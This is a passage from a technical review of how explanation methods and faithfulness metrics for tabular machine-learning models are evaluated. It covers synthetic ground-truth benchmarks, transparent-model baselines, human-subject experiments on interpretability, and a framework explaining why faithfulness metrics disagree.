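The remaining 14 or 15 columns are noise. To get a feature's true attribution, Katakam multiplied its distance from the average by the slope of the true score, then scaled the absolute values to add up to 1. Katakam then used the five methods to explain a neural network trained on the table, and measured how well their rankings correlated with the true ranking and how much of the attribution went to noise columns.

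| Method | Rank correlation: linear | sparse | interaction | Share on noise: linear | sparse | interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |

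LIME is close to the best in the linear regime and the worst in the other two, so a benchmark with only linear data would have been badly misleading.

The correlations look low partly because they can't reach 1. In the linear regime, 15 of the 20 true attributions are tied at 0. A method that gives those columns tiny but unequal values can score at most 0.76, even if it ranks the five columns with nonzero attributions perfectly. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is close to that limit.

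Katakam's definition of the truth also favours some methods. Take the score x₀x₁ + x₂ for a row where x₀ = x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, with averages of 0. Katakam's definition multiplies distance by slope, which gives 1, 1 and 0.8. This counts the product x₀x₁ twice and ranks x₂ last. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which rank x₂ first. SHAP therefore scores lower here because it divides the product between its two factors. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, multiplies distance by a filtered slope, so it closely resembles the definition it is tested against.

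Overfitting is a bigger problem. In the sparse and interaction regimes, the network classified every training row correctly, although the labels contained random noise that no formula could predict. It must have memorised some of that noise, probably using the noise columns. If so, a faithful explanation should attribute some of the network's output to those columns. Input × Gradient applies to the network the same calculation that Katakam applies to the formula to get the true attributions, and it assigns about half of the attribution to noise columns in both regimes. AGOP-IxG removes much of that half, so it may describe the formula better but the network worse.

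Katakam left misclassified rows out of the comparison because the network may have used different features to classify them, though it may also have done so for rows it classified correctly.

### Networks built by hand

Building the model by hand guarantees that it follows the formula. In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues pair artificial tables with small neural networks whose weights they set by hand. Each pair isolates one kind of model behaviour, as a unit test isolates one function of a program. XAI-Units is used to score explanation methods, usually by the average squared difference between a method's attributions and the true ones.

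For a network that computes a weighted sum, the true attributions come from ablation to a baseline of 0. Six of the seven methods tested had no error and the other had almost none. When features interact, the order of ablation matters, and Lee and colleagues had to choose one. In one of their examples, the weight of a client's salary x depends on whether the client is young (c = 0) or old (c = 1). They remove the salary first and the age group second:

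$$a_x=f(x,c)-f(0,c),\qquad a_c=f(0,c)-f(0,0)$$

Suppose the weight is 1 for young clients and 3 for old ones, and an old client has a salary of 2. The output is 6. These formulas give all 6 points to salary and 0 to age, because age makes no difference once the salary is removed. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the two features and give 4 to salary and 2 to age. Even exact Shapley values would therefore have an error on this test. The sampled values had an error of 0.073, while Integrated Gradients had none.

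For networks in which one feature cancels another, Lee and colleagues reverse the order and remove the cancelling feature first, while the feature it cancels is still present. For an either-or rule, they divide the credit equally among the features that are true. Dividing the credit this way gives each of the applicant's two late-payment records half of the three points, as the Shapley values do. Their rule for weighted sums would give each record 0, as ablation does. The benchmark therefore contains both answers to the two-bureau question. It provides no true attributions for more general logical formulas because Lee and colleagues, although they know these formulas completely, found it difficult to define a baseline.

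Some of the networks treat 0 as a meaningful value, like a heart rate of 0, and Lee and colleagues want explanations to give such a feature credit. But they define the true attribution as the effect of resetting the feature to 0, which conflicts with this stated aim. Resetting a feature that is already 0 changes nothing, so its true attribution is 0.

XAI-Units is more useful for finding faults that would count as faults under any convention. Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling are meant to estimate the same values, yet their errors on the hand-built either-or network were 0.352 and 0.010, so Kernel SHAP's estimates must have been poor at the settings used. Another network has columns that add the same amount to every class's score and so cannot affect the prediction. DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through the layers, gave these columns large attributions, with an average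 error of about 63. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library, and the error fell to 0 when they corrected it.

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tables, which shows how well results from hand-built networks apply to trained ones. On the cancellation task, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that gradients are less likely to vanish. They acknowledge that performance on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance.

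### The truth from small steps

One can also train a network and then derive the truth from its behaviour, so that it doesn't matter whether it learned the formula. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do this for images, time series and tables. Their tabular data have three features, each with evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A row gets the label 1 if

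$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

They trained a network on these rows, lowered one feature by one step, and recorded how far the network's output fell. That fall is the feature's true attribution. This method largely avoids rows that could not occur in the table, producing them only when the feature was already at 0.

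They used the result to grade explanation methods by how much their attributions overlapped with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Gradient, which measures the slope of the output with respect to each feature, scored 0.980. LORE, a rule-based method adapted to give attributions, came next with 0.784. Integrated Gradients scored 0.642, DeepLIFT 0.636, Kernel SHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

Gradient wins almost by definition, because the fall over a very small step is roughly the slope times the length of the step. Kernel SHAP, with its baseline of 0, measures what happens when a feature goes all the way to 0. These can be very different. For a row with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, the weighted sum in the formula changes as follows:

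| Change | Fall due to x₁ | Fall due to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature by 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.0039 |
| Set the feature to 0 | 0.494 | 0.039 |

x₂ is three times as important as x₁ by the first standard, but x₁ is about 13 times as important as x₂ by the second. Sampling error is unlikely to explain Kernel SHAP's low score, because three features have only eight subsets and it drew 25 samples. The benchmark measured a different kind of importance from the one Kernel SHAP estimates.

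### Transparent models as the standard

Another source of truth is a trained model that people can read. OpenXAI includes logistic regressions, and Agarwal and colleagues treat the coefficients as the true explanation when they grade explanation methods. Feature agreement is the share of a method's top k features whose coefficients are among the k largest. Related scores also measure whether the order and signs match.

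Coefficients describe the model exactly, but they are only one of several ways to rank its features. Suppose the log-odds are 2x₁ + x₂, the baseline is 0, and an applicant has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3. The coefficients rank x₁ first. The Shapley values of the log-odds are 0.2 and 3, so they rank x₂ first, which better explains why this applicant's score differs from the baseline. Measured against the coefficients, the Shapley values would score 0 on feature agreement with k = 1, while the gradient of the log-odds would get a perfect score for every applicant because it consists of the coefficients.

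The study that tests metrics uses decision trees. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained regression trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, with labels calculated from the number of each shape. They turned every image into a single row with one column per pixel, or 16,384 columns. The procedure was as follows:

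1. Train a tree on 50,000 images.
2. For each of 2,000 other images, follow the path through the tree and list the pixels tested on the way. Give each pixel an importance based on impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are that a good test reduces.
3. Treat this list as a perfect explanation and score it with four faithfulness metrics.
4. Repeat with textured backgrounds instead of black ones, so that replacing pixels produces stranger images.

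| Metric | Expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Region perturbation works like selectivity but removes whole regions, and here a higher score is better. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use.

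From one background to the other, both correlation metrics dropped sharply and infidelity rose from about 6 to many millions, although each tree's explanations came from the same procedure. This is worrying because it suggests that the metrics depend heavily on how the model responds to the replaced pixels.

The metrics' failure to reach 1 is much weaker evidence against them, because the "perfect" explanation does not describe what they measure. Suppose a bank trains a regression tree on the two-bureau scores, with all eight kinds of applicant equally common. A and B reduce the variance of the score by the same amount, so the tree may test either one first. If it starts with A, it then tests only C for our applicant, who has A = 1. The variance falls by 9/16 at A and 1/4 at C, so the explanation is (0.56, 0, 0.25). If the tree starts with B, the explanation is (0, 0.56, 0.25). The two trees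 give every applicant the same score, but their "perfect" explanations for her are different.

In the tree that starts with A, removing A sends the applicant down the other branch, where B keeps her score at 4. The falls from single removals are still (0, 0, 1), so the faithfulness estimate, which is their correlation with (0.56, 0, 0.25), is −0.06. The explanation correctly lists the features used on her path through the tree, and the metric correctly shows that these differ from the features whose removal would change her score.

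The expected scores for the other two metrics are no better justified. Infidelity compares attributions with changes in the output, but the attributions here are reductions in variance, which are in squared units, so there is no reason for the two to match. Region perturbation measures how far the output falls. No image in the study has a label above 11/12, and an image without shapes has the label 0, so deleting every shape should lower the output by less than 1, however good the explanation.

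The study also included no wrong explanations. A metric that always returned 1 would have passed with a perfect result.

### A known formula with two right answers

The two-bureau formula fully describes how the model works, but it does not determine which attribution to use as the truth. For the same applicant, (1.5, 1.5, 1) and (0, 0, 1) can both be calculated from the formula, and each is correct under a different convention.

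This undermines a simple test of metrics. If the tester takes (0, 0, 1) as the true explanation and (1.5, 1.5, 1) as the wrong one, the faithfulness estimate passes and faithfulness correlation with pairs fails. Swapping the two explanations reverses the results, even though the metrics haven't changed.

A fairer test uses explanations that are wrong under both conventions. Add column D again, the collection agency's record, which the model never uses. Both conventions give it 0. Then make a false copy of each explanation that gives D one point, and see whether the metrics prefer the original:

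| Metric | Shapley, D = 0 | Shapley, D = 1 | Ablation, D = 0 | Ablation, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness correlation, pairs | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The two metrics rank Shapley values and ablation differently, but in every comparison both give the original a higher score than its false copy, which credits an unused column. This is modest evidence that they detect something about faithfulness.

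This test suits explanations that are meant to show which columns the model uses. Under conditional replacement, D can deserve credit even if the model doesn't use it, because it carries the same information as A and B.

### One method's output as the truth for another

When no known explanation is available, researchers sometimes use the output of an established method instead. In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) explain a language model that they fine-tuned to classify table rows written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Their method deletes whole fields in many combinations and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change. For comparison, they trained XGBoost on the same task, explained it with TreeSHAP, and called the result a "proxy ground truth".

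On the Adult Income data, TabSHAP's overall ranking of the features for the language model had a correlation of about 0.65 with TreeSHAP's ranking for XGBoost. If TreeSHAP's ranking were the truth for both models, this would mean that TabSHAP makes substantial errors. Chaudhary and colleagues instead conclude that the two models work differently, with the language model relying more on text-rich features such as occupation. They may well be right, but the correlation could be just as low if the models worked alike and TabSHAP were inaccurate. A correlation of 1 would also be hard to interpret, since explanations of the two models should differ wherever the models do.

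The deletion test is more relevant because it uses the language model itself. The model's confidence fell faster when fields were removed in the order TabSHAP ranked them than in the order XGBoost did. However, the test deletes fields in the same way as TabSHAP, so it shares some of the method's logic.

A proxy is sound when it calculates the same quantity for the same model more accurately than the method being tested. For example, comparing Kernel SHAP with TreeSHAP can show how much sampling error Kernel SHAP has on a particular set of trees, provided that both use the same baseline. This comparison does not test whether Shapley values are the right kind of explanation.

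### From small models to boosted ensembles

None of these studies tested metrics on a large boosted ensemble, the kind of model that many banks would want to explain. Katakam used one type of neural network and lists the lack of tree-based models as a limitation. XAI-Units also uses neural networks, and the test of metrics used single decision trees.

There is good reason to doubt that a metric that works on small models will also work on real tables, which may have 100 overlapping columns. With that many columns, a metric can try only a tiny sample of the possible removals, and more of the changed rows could not occur in real data. Changing the background alone cut faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30, which adds to the doubt. Failure on a small model is more informative, because if a metric cannot detect that an explanation credits an unused column among four, there is little reason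 to trust it with 100.

But a tester does not need a small model. The workings of a boosted ensemble are as known as those of the two-bureau model, in the sense that anyone with access can print every split of every tree. The ensemble is a black box because people can't take in thousands of splits at once, but a computer can process them all. TreeSHAP and ablation both give exact attributions for the ensemble, and columns that no tree tests are easy to list.

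A bank could therefore test metrics on the ensemble it uses. It would choose a convention, calculate the exact attributions for a few hundred applicants, and make damaged copies, for example by moving some of the attribution to an unused column or by swapping two features' attributions that differ widely. The share of cases in which a metric rates the exact version as better would show how well it detects such damage on that model and table. The bank would have to repeat the test for each convention it cares about, because a metric that detects damage in ablation scores may miss the same damage in Shapley values.

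## Testing metrics against what people can do

A bank can score damaged copies of exact attributions to find out whether a metric detects the damage. It needs experiments with people to find out whether loan officers catch more wrong refusals, or applicants make better plans, when their explanations have higher scores. The results of these experiments often cast doubt on the metrics.

### Three levels of evaluation

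Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation gives real users their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Success means doing the task better, for example by catching more errors. An important comparison is with explanations that people write for each other.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified version of the task. Laypeople can take part, so the experiment costs less and can include more participants.
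- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal measure. Counts of rules, infidelity and entropy all belong here.

They also suggest tasks for the second level. In forward simulation, a participant sees a row and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The right answer is the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and says what would have to change to get a different one. In a simpler task, the participant sees two explanations and picks the better one.

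Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without people most appropriate when someone has already validated the model class or measure, for instance with human-grounded experiments. A researcher who reports that a new method gives shorter explanations is assuming that shorter explanations help people. Researchers can test this assumption, because if a metric measures something people need, they should perform better with the models or explanations it scores higher.

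To find out which measures matter, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people did that task with that method. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell would require an experiment in a real application. Three years later, in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) still found that most proposed methods relied on benchmark datasets and lacked a clear use or intended user.

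### Apartment prices with two or eight features

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough test of model size and transparency. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The regression used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. The two regressions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so the conditions differed mainly in what participants saw.

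In the first experiment, each participant judged 12 apartments. She guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave her own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, u_m her guess about the model and u_a her own estimate, then

$$\text{simulation error}=|m-u_m|,\qquad \text{deviation}=|m-u_a|$$

A small simulation error means that a participant can predict the model's output, and a small deviation means that she follows it. Following the model was wise for typical apartments, because it was more accurate than the participants. But the model priced the last two apartments too high, so following it there was unwise. These apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model adds $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there are.

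| Experiment | Participants | Predicting the model | Following it on typical apartments | Correcting it on a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | best with two visible features | no significant difference | worse with visible coefficients |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | best with two visible features | no significant difference | worse with visible coefficients |
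| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | – | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 4. Warning about odd layouts | 800 | – | – | worse with visible coefficients, but only without the warning |

The column on following the model compares the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one, which most people would expect to differ most.

These results support size metrics on only one task. Among the visible models, the one with fewer coefficients was easier to predict, as such metrics imply. But people were no more willing to follow its good predictions, and in the first two experiments, people who could see coefficients were worse at correcting a bad prediction.

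Metrics based on the model's class do worse. They would give every version the same score, because all were linear regressions, but people's performance differed between versions. Showing the coefficients could even make a model harder to predict. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, participants were worst at predicting the eight-feature model when its coefficients were visible.

The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model. Participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, then saw its predictions and gave final estimates. The measure was the weight of advice:

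$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ is the final one. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Relabelling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

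The disadvantage of visible coefficients did not appear in the third experiment. To explain the difference, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues afterwards suggested that in the first two experiments the coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself, and that people may have stuck too closely to their earlier guess about the model.

The fourth experiment tested this account. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, and some saw a one-line message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. The model was the same throughout, so no metric of the model could have revealed this problem.

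Transparency can still help developers find errors. The researchers themselves used the coefficients to work out which apartments the model would misprice. The participants were laypeople doing a familiar task with a single kind of model, and doctors or data scientists might behave differently.

### Formulas, trees and rules

Other experiments compared formats. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had people answer questions about classification models presented as trees, rules or decision tables, which list combinations of conditions next to their outcomes. People answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence when they used tables, and voted them the easiest to use. Larger models led to slower and less accurate answers, which supports using size metrics to compare models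 in the same format.

A table, a tree and a set of rules can all express the same policy, so any difference in how well people understand them comes from the format rather than from what the model does. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning (2018)* similarly reports that people understood decisions faster and more accurately with decision sets, whose if–then rules are independent, than with decision lists, whose rules apply in order. To read the fifth rule of a list correctly, a person has to check that the first four do not apply, and counting conditions does not measure this extra work.

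Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), compared model classes on two public-policy problems. One model predicted which Portuguese students would fail, and the other which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. Each study had 168 participants, who worked in education for the first and in real estate for the second. Everyone used one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP values). With each model they did two tasks:

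1. Predict how the model would classify a given student or house.
2. Name the feature that mattered most to the model overall, out of five.

They also answered questions about how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

Participants did not perform significantly better with interpretable models than with black boxes on either task in either study. They even rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing. (Bell and colleagues' discussion says that none of the four measures differed, but their own statistics contradict this for confusion.)

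The experiment doesn't show that people understand a random forest as well as a tree, because even the random forest came with an explanation. Every participant saw how important each feature was to the model overall. For the random forest without SHAP values, darker rows marked the more important features, so participants could do the second task by finding the darkest row. The experiment therefore compared a short summary of feature importance with that summary plus a tree, a formula or a SHAP chart. The second task also confused some participants, who saw an individual student or house and named the feature that mattered most for that case instead of the one that mattered most overall.

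The comparison between the two interpretable models is more informative for metrics:

| Measure | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | no significant difference | better with the tree |
| Naming the most important feature | better with the regression | better with the regression |
| Feeling of understanding | higher for the tree | no significant difference |
| Confusion | higher for the regression | no significant difference |

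A reader can follow a tree to its prediction for a particular house without any arithmetic. A linear model's formula lists a weight for every feature, so it is easier to see which features matter overall. Results in complexity theory also show that whether a tree or a linear model is easier to interpret depends on the question, though they cover different questions and measure how much computation is needed to answer them.

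People struggled to identify the most important feature from a decision tree. Of the 76 participants who saw the tree in the housing study, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the house grade, so at most 30 can have been right. With the regression, 71 of 84 chose the house grade. Bell and colleagues found that people often picked the feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, despite having clear information about feature importance. A metric based on a tree's depth or number of leaves would not detect this problem, because even a small tree has a feature at the top.

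About a third of the time, participants said the model confused them. In the education study, confused participants were much worse at predicting the output, except when they had the random forest without SHAP values. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that extra information helps some people and overloads others. Alternatively, people who found the task hard for other reasons may have reported more confusion. Either way, a single score for a model describes, at best, how well an average reader understands it.

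### Perceived explainability

The ranking by Herm and colleagues, which puts trees above linear regression, is based instead on how explainable people found each class. An earlier study by Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) covered five algorithms and four datasets, with low and high stakes. Users perceived a much less gradual trade-off between performance and explainability than the usual chart shows, and the trade-off depended on the situation. In a later dissertation, Herm describes three groups of algorithms instead of a smooth line.

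This is good evidence that the chart is wrong about what users perceive, but it does not show what they can do. In Bell and colleagues' education study, participants felt they understood the tree better than the regression, which matches Herm's ranking, but they were worse at naming the most important feature when using the tree. A metric that ranks trees above regressions would therefore look valid when checked against participants' feelings but not when checked against their performance on that task.

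### Predicting models with post-hoc explanations

Experiments on post-hoc explanations face the same dependence on the task. Suppose that two groups of people see the two-bureau applicant's score of 4. One group gets the Shapley values (1.5, 1.5, 1), the other gets the ablation scores (0, 0, 1), and everyone predicts new scores by subtracting the numbers they see:

| What changes | True new score | Prediction from Shapley values | Prediction from ablation |
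|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau 1 deletes its record | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both bureaus delete their records | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Ablation would appear to help people more if an experiment asked only about the first change, and less if it asked only about the second. The rankings from faithfulness metrics reversed in the same way between single removals and pairs. Researchers who test explanations with people therefore still need to decide which question the explanation should answer.

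Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output on text and tabular data. They compared five explanation methods, including LIME and Anchors. In the forward test, people studied cases with explanations and then predicted the output for new cases without explanations, because an explanation can reveal the model's output for the case it describes. In the counterfactual test, people predicted how changing a case would affect the output.

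Few methods clearly helped. LIME improved people's predictions on tabular data, and a method that showed similar cases helped in the counterfactual test. Participants also rated the explanations, but high ratings did not predict which explanations helped.

Despite its success in Hase and Bansal's study, LIME had the worst faithfulness estimates in 19 of 20 comparisons in the benchmark on 32 datasets. The two studies used different settings, so this isn't clear evidence that the metric fails to predict human performance. Hase and Bansal also tested neither SHAP nor ablation, so we can't tell whether people would have done better with the methods that score better on the metric.

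### Fraud analysts and data scientists

Few people have to predict a model's output as part of their job. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém et al., 2021) reports an application-grounded test with fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. In the first of three stages, the analysts had only the transaction data. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for tree models).

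The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding explanations recovered part of the loss. Without the data-only stage, the experiment would have shown only the improvement from adding explanations.

The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied so little from case to case. Explanations that hardly change tend to do well on stability metrics, just as the lender would by always giving "high debt" as the reason. Here that made them less useful to the analysts, who had to tell one transaction from another.

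Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and others then repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), with a design closer to how analysts would use the model in practice. They found no evidence that any of the three methods improved the analysts' performance. Their conclusions differed sharply from the first experiment's, although the task was the same. Anyone validating a metric against analysts' decisions would therefore have to decide which version of the experiment to trust.

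Experts also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used two tools, one showing the curves of a generalized additive model and the other showing SHAP values. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The additive model's curves were certainly faithful, because they are the model itself.

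### Satisfaction, trust and performance

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than measuring what they can do with it, but the answers can mislead, as Hase and Bansal's ratings did. Bell and colleagues cite two further cases. In a field experiment, explanations made people more confident but barely affected the quality of their final decisions. In an employment service, users preferred a system with explanations that made no sense to them over one with no explanations.

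In the first apartment experiment, participants reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence did not appear again in the second experiment.

Trust needs particular care. Löfström and colleagues distinguish it from appropriate trust, which is the ability to tell a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones and act accordingly. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 loan decisions right. One officer accepts all 100. Another accepts 85 of the correct decisions and rejects 8 of the wrong ones:

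| | Decisions accepted | Decisions judged rightly |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | 100 | 90 |
| Second officer | 87 | 93 |

The second officer uses the model better, but the first trusts it more, so the explanation shown to the first would score higher on a questionnaire about trust.

A questionnaire may not separate trust from the other qualities it lists. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared two explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was a short text by a large language model. Participants rated the explanations on six scales: understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (mental effort).

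Each scale was reliable, in that the answers to its own questions agreed well. But the five scales other than cognitive load correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.99, including 0.99 for satisfaction and understandability. Cognitive load correlated with the other scales at only 0.21 to 0.35.

A common test requires a scale to be more closely related to its own questions than to any other scale. The satisfaction scale failed, with a figure of 0.87 for its own questions and 0.99 for the understandability scale. Naveed and colleagues attribute the overlap to a halo effect, in which a general liking for something raises every rating of it. The format may have added to this, because participants rated the two explanations against each other, and someone who preferred the text could mark it as better on every question.

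The task used text, so the exact correlations may not hold for tabular data. The halo effect probably still occurs, since it doesn't depend on the type of data. When a study reports improvements in satisfaction, trust and understandability, all three ratings may therefore reflect a single improvement.

The participants clearly preferred the text explanation on all six scales, but Naveed and colleagues did not measure its faithfulness or the participants' behaviour. They had the language model read a review, classify it and justify its classification with cues that people use themselves, such as excessive detail or a promotional tone. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Such a text could please readers even if the cues had played no part in the classification. The researchers acknowledge a tension between faithful and useful explanations.

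### Faithful explanations that fail, and false ones that work

Defenders of faithfulness metrics can reply that people may perform poorly because of how an explanation is presented. An explanation can describe the model perfectly and still be too long, badly laid out or unfamiliar to its readers. On this view, poor human performance with high-scoring explanations is not evidence against the metric.

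In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood the stated content of feature importance explanations and plots of the model's decision surface better than that of counterfactuals or the model's architecture. The architecture contained complete information about the model, but participants who saw it first did not gain an advantage on later tasks. The architecture could reasonably get a perfect score on a faithfulness metric and still be a poor choice for these readers.

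People also over-interpret what an explanation leaves unspecified, which is the problem the study's title refers to. The applicant makes this mistake when she takes (0, 0, 1) to mean that her late payment did not matter. Whether the explanation or the applicant is to blame depends partly on what the lender told her the numbers meant.

If presentation can make a faithful explanation fail to help people, favourable results from human studies can't validate a faithfulness metric on their own. People may have done well because the explanation was short or the chart was clear.

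People can also predict a model's decisions correctly from a false explanation. In the four-column credit table, the collection agency's record, D, always agrees with the two late-payment records, although the model never uses it. Participants who read that the lender refuses people because of D will therefore predict every decision correctly. This explanation would get a perfect score in a forward simulation test, but a lender that cited D in a credit notice would break the law.

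To separate faithfulness from presentation, an experimenter can hold the presentation fixed and change only the content:

1. Choose a task and the convention that fits it, such as single removals for questions about deleting one record.
2. Calculate exact attributions for a set of applicants, and make copies with small, medium and large errors.
3. Show all versions in the same format and at the same length, and assign them to participants at random.
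4. Measure how well people do the task with each version, and calculate the metric's score for it.
5. Check whether performance falls as the score gets worse.

None of the experiments on post-hoc explanations above did this or otherwise compared automatic scores with people's performance. Comparing only a few explanation methods gives too few data points to test a metric. With three methods, as in the fraud experiments, the correlation between metric scores and human performance would have to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with five it would have to exceed about 0.88. Damaged copies provide many more data points, and they differ only in the property that the metric is meant to measure.

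In this design, if people's performance falls along with the scores, the metric detects errors that matter for the task. But the metric may still be right about the errors when only the scores fall. For example, suppose a damaged copy moves all of A's 1.5 points to D. A good metric should score the copy lower because it is false. People who use it to predict the lender's decisions will still do as well as before, because A and D always agree, but it would mislead an auditor who needs to know which columns the lender uses.

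## Choosing a metric by what the explanation claims

Whether moving A's points to D counts as an error depends on what people use the explanation to claim, because an explanation's accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is why faithfulness metrics disagree in general.

An attribution is a list of numbers that people can interpret in different ways. A lender could use (1.5, 1.5, 1) to claim that the applicant's score will fall by 1.5 if one bureau deletes its record, or that the late payment outweighs her debt. For the two-bureau model, the first claim is false and the second is true.

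### Three choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues split a faithfulness metric into three parts: the comparisons it makes between the original row and changed rows, the mark it gives each comparison, and the way it combines the marks. In their notation,

$$\text{faithfulness}=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

Here ω is one comparison, ν determines which comparisons the metric makes and how often, ℓ is the mark, and 𝒜 is the rule for combining marks, usually an average. Higher is always better, so a metric such as infidelity changes its sign. Two familiar metrics look like this:

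| Part | Infidelity | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Rows with various sets of features replaced, the same sets for every explanation | One row, with the explanation's top features replaced |
| Mark | Minus the squared gap between the fall the attribution implies and the actual fall | The actual fall |
| Combination | Average | Average (of a single mark) |

Infidelity measures how well the attribution's values predict the model's response to changes the evaluator chose, whereas comprehensiveness uses the attribution only to decide which features to remove. That is why the made-up explanation (0, 0, 4) got the same comprehensiveness as ablation but a much worse infidelity.

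A metric fits the framework only if it evaluates explanations using the model's scores for the original and changed rows. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form, and each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does. The eight fall into three families. The first measures whether the attribution values match the changes in the score, the second whether the score changes when the important features do, and the third whether the score is preserved when only those features remain.

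### Why the metrics disagree

Two metrics that rank the same explanations differently could do so for three reasons:

- **Rival concepts.** Their designers disagree about what faithfulness is, as people disagree about what fairness is.
- **Different specifications.** Their designers agree that an explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but they test different claims about that behaviour.
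- **Measurement error.** The metrics are meant to measure the same quantity, and at least one of them measures it badly.

Shanklin and colleagues think the eight metrics disagree mostly because they are specified differently. All eight accept the model's scores as the standard of accuracy, which counts against rival concepts as the explanation. Measurement error also fits poorly, because the rewritten versions of the metrics reproduce the originals exactly and still define different quantities, so they would disagree even if each were estimated perfectly.

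The two-bureau example supports this. Its rankings reverse between single and paired removals, and measurement error can't cause the reversal because every fall is exact.

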